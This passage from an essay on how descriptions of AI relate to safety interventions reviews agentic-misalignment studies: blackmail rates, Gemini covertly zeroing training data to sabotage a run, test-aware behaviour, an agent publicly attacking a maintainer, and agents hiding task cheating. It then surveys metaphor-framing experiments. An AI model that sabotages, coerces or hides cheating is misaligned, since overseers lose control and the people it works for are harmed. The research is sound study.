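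The same model chose harm in 74 per cent of replies when it had to issue a command to software, compared with 48 per cent when it described its next action in a sentence. This difference fits the gap Kutasov and colleagues found in training better than it fits a preference for drama. Jaipersaud and Creager also found that the model chose harm more often when its goal was more important and refused more often when the harm was more severe, which is consistent with the inequality for Alex.

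When the model had to find the facts in a mailbox itself, its rate of harmful action fell to 2.8 per cent, but in 84 per cent of runs it never reached a decision. A low blackmail rate can therefore mean that a model didn't get far enough to choose.

### Newer models in a different plot

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reported that Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and described new failures found by searching for them. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent on a project that will remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini has objected that the model could no longer withdraw consent. The project leader restricts Gemini's right to post and schedules the run anyway.

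In the clearest transcript, Gemini secretly replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the run appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly in another 8. Of the other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, and only once, though all of them sometimes intervened openly.

Nobody was threatening to replace Gemini, so self-preservation doesn't explain this. An agent protecting its values might act this way, and so might a character in a story about an AI that defends another AI. Under the institution frame, the closed channel would be the cause. But the other models faced the same restriction and rarely resorted to secrecy, so it can't be the whole explanation.

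Whether Gemini said it might be in a test made little difference to how often it sabotaged covertly. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it said this and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. The numbers are small, but the gap is much smaller than the one for Claude Opus 4.

Something similar has happened outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe how a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a change of mind. Whatever the agent was doing internally, the maintainer would have been better off if a person had needed to approve the post.

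### Combining the remedies

Several of the remedies work together. Summit Bridge could have given Alex access to fewer messages, required approval for outgoing mail, offered a channel for objections and used a model with better character training. The company wouldn't have had to decide which explanation was right. If the training had failed, the approval step might still have caught the threat.

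A channel for objections conflicts with containment if objections can delay a shutdown, because a system that wants to survive could keep objecting. But if objections can't delay a shutdown, such a system has no reason to prefer the channel to blackmail. One compromise would be to switch the system off first, keep a copy and review its objection afterwards, though that would reassure only a system that trusted the company to restore it.

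A vivid account of blackmail helps governance by persuading policymakers, but it may hurt character training by adding another story about a dangerous AI to the text developers use to train the next models. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before the study came out, so that the pretraining data could not include accounts of the scenario. Developers can filter such accounts out of the training data, but they are unlikely to catch every retelling.

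Testing and trust are harder to reconcile. When Hryszko added a passage telling the models that their colleagues valued them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion fell from 41.5 to 19 per cent. A passage about doubts and a coming performance review made no significant difference, which suggests that companies can monitor a model openly without making it more coercive. But the reassuring passage also falsely told the model that it was not being tested.

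Anyone who suspects that a model behaves well only in tests has a reason to deceive it in this way. Sutradhar and Roger tried to make the deception more reliable by training a model to accept whatever facts the prompt gave it. The training itself cut blackmail from 121 to 33 of 240 runs, so the model they could deceive no longer behaved like the one they wanted to test. If developers routinely tell models in tests that nobody is testing them, later models may also learn from published accounts of those tests to disbelieve that claim, even when it is true.

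## Whether the description causes the choice of intervention

Summit Bridge could have combined remedies from several frames, but across the field each description tends to go with its own remedy. This pattern has at least three possible explanations.

On the framing explanation, the description influences the choice of intervention. A researcher who pictures AI as a rival species looks for ways to confine it. With the same facts, the same researcher would have worked on something else if they had pictured a tool. On the advocacy explanation, the choice comes first. Someone who already wants a treaty calls AI a species because the word alarms legislators. On the forecast explanation, both the description and the choice come from a belief about what AI will be able to do. People who expect machines to outwit them within a few years have one reason to call them a species and a separate reason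 to want them contained, so the word doesn't affect which intervention they choose.

Forecasts alone can produce a strong correlation between how researchers describe AI and which intervention they favour. Suppose that half of all researchers expect superintelligence soon. Of these, 80 per cent call AI a species and 80 per cent want containment, and neither choice affects the other. Among the remaining researchers, both figures are 20 per cent. Then 68 per cent of those who call AI a species want containment, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. This 36-point gap disappears among researchers with the same forecast.

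Experiments that change only the words can test the framing explanation. To test the advocacy explanation, researchers can check whether the recommendation came before the description, and whether the same person describes AI differently to engineers and to legislators while asking both for the same thing. If the forecast explanation is right, people with the same forecast will recommend the same measures whatever they call AI, and people who change their forecast will change their recommendations.

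All three could be partly true, and documents such as the AI Act or the policies in Maas's review are rarely enough to tell them apart.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test of the framing explanation used a report about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on the invented city of Addison. In half the copies, crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. In the other half, it was a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same figures, with murders rising from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

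Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. They suggested hunting down the beast and killing or caging it, but finding the source of the virus and stopping its spread. Two coders, who didn't know which report each student had read, therefore sorted the students' answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and reform, such as reducing poverty. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. Most students said the statistics had influenced them, and only 15 named the metaphor.

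In later experiments in the series, which recruited people online, the reports differed by a single word, and the gap was still 17 points. In another version, people chose one of four topics to investigate before giving advice, and 40 per cent of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the virus group. The metaphor made no difference when it came in the last sentence instead of the first. Having people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before they read a report with no metaphor also had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by affecting how people interpret what follows, including ambiguous phrases such as "defense systems".

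The metaphor changed answers by 18 to 22 points in two of the experiments, while Republicans and other participants differed by 8 points.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments, one Dutch and three American, that did not reproduce this effect. They followed the design of *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), in which people picked from a list of policies, and added a version that called crime a "problem". The researchers also removed the ambiguous phrases from half the texts, and in two experiments they asked for people's views before they read anything. The metaphor had no significant effect in any of the four experiments. People did favour enforcement significantly more after reading about crime, whichever word they had seen.

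The first three experiments had about 250 people each, so they had little chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026. Enforcement measures made up an average of 1.05 of each person's two favourite policies in the beast group, 1.09 in the virus group and 1.10 in the problem group.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) bases its reply on the classification of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Everyone had counted these as enforcement, but when 242 new people rated the policies, they put neighbourhood watch on the side of reform, unlike the people who had rated it in 2011. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it and combined the relevant part of the large experiment with a new one. In the combined data, 34.0 per cent of the beast group and 29.6 per cent of the virus group chose enforcement. In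 a separate test with only two options, police patrols and education, 61.0 per cent of the beast group and 53.4 per cent of the virus group chose patrols.

The reclassification is reasonable, since it rests on a separate survey. But under the old classification the effect in the combined data was reversed, with the virus group favouring enforcement more. Because the direction of the effect depends on how one answer is classified, it is not a firm basis for a theory of policy.

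The results are easier to compare as values of d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. For percentages, a standard conversion is

d = (√3/π) × ln(odds ratio).

| Beast compared with virus | Support for enforcement | d |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical words | 74% and 56% | 0.44 |
| 2011, one word | 71% and 54% | 0.41 |
| 2014, largest experiment | 1.05 and 1.09 of two choices | −0.05 |
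| 2015, combined data, reclassified | 34.0% and 29.6% | 0.11 |
| 2015, two options | 61.0% and 53.4% | 0.17 |

In the two-option test, Republicans chose patrols 22 points more often than Democrats did, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors. The first study had been striking because it found the opposite, a larger gap between the metaphors than between the parties.

In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They excluded the 2011 crime study because it had no version without a metaphor. Compared with plain text, metaphors moved people in the expected direction by a d of 0.11. At that effect size, a random reader of the metaphor would lean further in its direction than a random reader of the plain text about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.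 Metaphors had no significant effect on what people intended to do.

For metaphorical words alone, d was 0.04. It was 0.22 for what Brugman and colleagues call metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a race by reporting who is ahead, even without racing words. These concepts are closer to how people in AI safety use the word "species", since the word comes with a whole argument. But a reporter who covers an election as a race also picks different facts, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts rather than the metaphor. The true effects may be smaller than these figures, because studies in journals reported larger effects (0.13) than dissertations and other less formal publications (0.05), though that difference could be chance.

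### Experiments and surveys about AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the description of AI itself. Their 815 American participants read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or mechanical wording. In the human-like version they read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

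Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. The wording had little or no effect. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect, so their result is better evidence that the wording doesn't matter much than simply failing to find a difference would be.

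The articles about catastrophe changed readers' views substantially. Readers also used more human-like terms than before when asked to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. So claims about danger affected both opinions and vocabulary, while vocabulary alone had little effect on opinions, much as the forecast explanation predicts. However, Hou and colleagues did not edit the wording of these articles, so readers may simply have copied human-like phrases from them.

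The experiment also did not test the choice that safety researchers face. It compared human-like wording with mechanical wording, which is not quite the difference between a species and a tool, and participants did not have to choose between containment and better specifications. The closest questions were about whether people could still switch off an advanced AI and whether testing could prevent misuse. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that years of exposure could have an effect that an hour of reading did not.

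Surveys find much stronger links, but can't show what causes what. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They grouped these into 20 common metaphors. Tools and brains each made up about 10 per cent, search engines 9 per cent, genies and similar beings 4 per cent, and thieves 0.5 per cent. Age, gender, ethnicity, AI use and the date of the survey accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Adding the metaphors, and how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, raised this to 21 per cent.

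However, people chose these metaphors themselves. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator may call AI a thief because of that experience, and would distrust it whatever it was called. Comparisons to a computer or search engine also became less common, and comparisons to an assistant, teacher or friend more common, while AI companies were releasing more capable chatbots. Cheng and colleagues did not ask which safety measures people wanted.

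*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) comes closer to policy and maps statistically which survey answers depend on which others. Whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both depended strongly on how useful they found it and how much they engaged with it. Their support for legal rules depended largely on a separate judgement about whether existing European regulation went far enough. One survey can't establish causes, but this pattern is closer to the forecast explanation than the framing one, because in it people's view of what AI does for them comes before the frame.

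### From lay readers to researchers

None of these experiments tested AI safety researchers. The effect on them is probably smaller, because they have read far more than one page about their subject and many have held a position for years. In the 2011 crime experiments, 49 per cent of Republicans' answers matched the metaphor, against 63 per cent of everyone else's, perhaps because many Republicans already had a firm view of crime. Steen and colleagues also discuss the idea that people rely on a metaphor only when they need it to understand the subject.

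By the same reasoning, the effect could also be larger where experts are uncertain. Nobody has a settled theory of what advanced AI will be like, and researchers can't look up the answer as criminologists can with the results of past policies. But evidence on whether knowledge weakens the effect is limited. Steen and colleagues cite some framing studies that found stronger effects on people who knew little about politics and others that found the reverse, while Brugman and colleagues had too few studies to test the question.

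The result about which topic people chose to investigate may be the most relevant to research, because a research agenda is largely a series of such choices. Suppose a description slightly favours one line of work, so that each round of reading and experiments multiplies the odds of continuing with it by 1.1. After ten rounds, an even choice would become a 72 per cent preference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that metaphors might build up influence like this, but they measured only one choice. Unlike readers of the Addison report, researchers also get results that contradict them.

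In principle, researchers in an experiment could all read the same account of a system's abilities and permissions, with only the description changed, and then divide a budget between containment, specification, governance and persona training. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, each group would need about 16/d² people, where d is the standardised effect size. An effect as large as the first crime result would require about 83 people in each group, but an effect of 0.11 would require more than 1,300. The field might have enough researchers for the first sample but would struggle to provide the second, so a small effect on experts could go undetected for a long time.

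### The agreement in Asterisk

Documents can show whether people who describe AI differently still recommend the same things. The scenario *AI 2027* describes systems that automate AI research and soon exceed human abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool. In November 2025, both groups of writers published a joint essay in *Asterisk* magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

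The essay emphasises "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as the best humans and do almost everything faster and cheaper.

| Subject | What both groups accept | What still divides them |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and have other defences | Whether those defences would hold against strong AGI |
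| Critical systems | Current AI should not control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
| Openness | Developers should disclose safety measures, admit independent auditors and protect whistleblowers and outside researchers | None stated |
| Government | Agencies need the expertise to follow AI progress | None stated |
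| Adoption | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | How fast and how far it will change the economy |
| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether automated research would cause an explosion in capability or run into bottlenecks |

People with very different pictures of AI can therefore agree on a long list of interventions, which counts against a strong version of the framing explanation. The list includes specification-like measures, such as disclosing the rules companies try to instil, and limits on what AI may control. One entry reverses the usual match between description and intervention, because the group that expects something like a rival intelligence is more open to giving AI authority one day, once there is proof that the system is aligned.

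The joint essay's first two points support the forecast explanation more directly. Both groups call AI a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Both accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. So the description depends on the forecast, and the groups' forecasts differ. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

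A list of agreements is a biased sample of the two sides' views because it leaves out anything contested. The joint essay does not discuss licensing developers, capping training runs or restricting open models. But early in the project, at a workshop in July 2025, participants from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

The remaining dispute is mostly about the period after their forecasts diverge. The AI Futures Project had objected to relying on control without alignment and to giving "speculative" risks a low priority. The first objection matters less if systems stay near human level, because people can still check what the systems do.

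The year after the essay provided a rough test. Both groups had expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently by early 2029, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 already cast doubt on that forecast. If forecasts explain the recommendations, Narayanan and Kapoor should have moved towards the other side's. They moved a little, on testing before release and early warning of self-improvement, but kept resilience as their central recommendation. Perhaps they see mathematical proofs as weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Perhaps the frame also affects which evidence they find relevant, as the placing of the metaphor did in the crime reports. A guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, includes a section on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

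### Several descriptions inside Anthropic

People within a single company share many of the same facts and presumably discuss their forecasts. Yet Anthropic's staff have described AI in several ways, and the company uses several kinds of safeguard. If the description determined the choice of intervention, Anthropic would probably have settled on one description and one kind of safeguard.

| Source | Description of AI | Intervention it supports |
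|---|---|---|
| Clark's essay of 2025 | A mysterious creature | Public pressure on companies to disclose more |
| The blackmail study | A possible insider threat | Limited access and human approval |
| The persona selection model and Claude's constitution | A character | Training on examples, reasons and stories |
| The interpretability team's priorities | A network whose written reasoning may be incomplete | Monitors that inspect internal activity |

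Morris (2026), a computer scientist writing in *VET*, reports that Anthropic appointed an ethicist to study AI welfare and ends some angry conversations in case they could harm Claude. Morris also says that the constitution has come to resemble a parent teaching a child. These measures treat AI as a possible victim, but the company can also treat it as a possible intruder.

Some of the variety in descriptions looks like advocacy. The blackmail study was partly aimed at policymakers, and corporate security departments already know the term "insider threat". Choosing a description to suit the audience need not be cynical, since teachers also pick different comparisons for different classes.

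The division of work probably explains much of the rest of the correlation between descriptions and interventions. People who choose training text have to ask what sort of character it implies, while people who set permissions have to ask what an employee with bad intentions could do with them. In both cases the description comes from the work. As in the advocacy explanation, the intervention comes first, but nobody has to be trying to persuade anyone. If so, the correlation is weak evidence that descriptions influence the choice of intervention, because a team that changed jobs might change its metaphors too.

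Morris sorts public discussion of AI by valence (how good or bad AI seems), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will advance and spread). None of the three is about what kind of thing AI is, and effectiveness and trajectory are largely matters of fact and prediction. This scheme fits the forecast explanation, but sorting opinions can't show what caused them.

The scheme also shows why a forecast alone does not explain which intervention someone favours. The views Morris calls AI hype and AI doom both predict powerful systems soon, but differ over whether that would be good. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, appears under both headings, for writing the optimistic essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and for signing a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Someone who expects both great benefits and great danger has a reason to build AI and to spend heavily on controlling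 it, however they describe it.

### Whether to distrust every metaphor

If descriptions can mislead, one response is to avoid them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that modern AI is a fundamentally new kind of thing, and that people should distrust any article whose argument is that AI is like X and must therefore cause Y. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* reviews about ten comparisons and finds that most capture one aspect of AI but mislead about others.

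The clearest case is the "stochastic parrot", which presents a language model as a machine for stitching together phrases. Training does reward a model for predicting text. By Barak's calculation, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters was only slightly better at this than the one with 13 billion, giving the correct next token a typical probability of 17.7 per cent, against 14 per cent for the smaller model. Yet the larger model subtracted three-digit numbers correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, against 9.2 per cent for the smaller one. Somebody who thought only about parroting would have expected a small improvement in subtraction.

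Barak makes similar complaints about the frames behind the main safety interventions. Comparing AI with markets and bureaucracies leaves out AI's use as a tutor or programmer. Calling AI a "new species" assumes that intelligence is a single scale and that it comes with agency, as it happened to in human evolution. Barak is sure that some AI will eventually resemble an individual creature, but doubts that all or even most strong AIs will. Barak mentions the simulator alongside the shoggoth, which he jokingly calls a perfect metaphor because nobody knows what a shoggoth is.

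The argument about species is partly right, since it would be a mistake to confine a translation system because a different system might seek power. But containment would be justified even if only one sufficiently capable system could escape, and Barak grants that such creatures will exist. Their number affects which systems the rules should cover, but not whether rules are needed.

Rejecting a metaphor also doesn't remove the need for a forecast. Barak thought the genie, which grants a wish literally and harmfully, describes a familiar problem in machine learning, where a system fits a proxy for the real objective too closely. Engineers often fix this by stopping training early or adjusting a single setting. In 2026, some agents cheated on their tasks and hid it, which suggests the problem is harder to fix than that. Experiments are needed to find out, because neither the genie nor the comparison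 with ordinary overfitting can settle the question.

Barak uses metaphors in teaching and does not want to abolish them, but recommends making narrower claims, such as that a particular aspect of AI is like X, or that a certain type of system is like X when people use it in a certain way. This would improve many arguments about AI safety. For example, the claim that "an email agent with permission to send messages is like an employee whom nobody supervises" supports one specific precaution, and a reader can check whether the agent has that permission.

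The usual reply is that plain language has assumptions of its own. Thibodeau and Boroditsky made this point about calling crime a "problem". They had people rate the word alongside "beast", "virus" and "horrific problem", and concluded that replacing a metaphor also changes how vivid and alarming a sentence is. Hou and colleagues' mechanical texts also show this. The human-like version said that recommender systems influence what people buy, while the mechanical version said that companies use the systems to influence what people buy. The mechanical wording no longer suggests that the systems themselves do the influencing, but it does suggest that companies are responsible.

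"Tool" can also seem neutral. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* quotes a description of it as "perhaps the most insidious metaphor" because it carries values while appearing to have none. The blog also quotes Michiel Smit on copyright. If AI is a brain, training it on books is a kind of learning, which copyright law should allow. If it is a tool like a camera, the person who uses it should own the pictures. A company that wanted both results could change how it describes its product from one lawsuit to the next.

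Some descriptions still fit the facts better than others. A court can ask what the system copied during training and how much the user contributed to a picture, and the answers will fit one comparison better than the other. The experiments also make the lack of neutral words less worrying, at least for readers who see a text once. In Hou and colleagues' study, changing who did the influencing in a sentence had little effect on whom people held responsible, while articles that made claims about catastrophe changed their minds.
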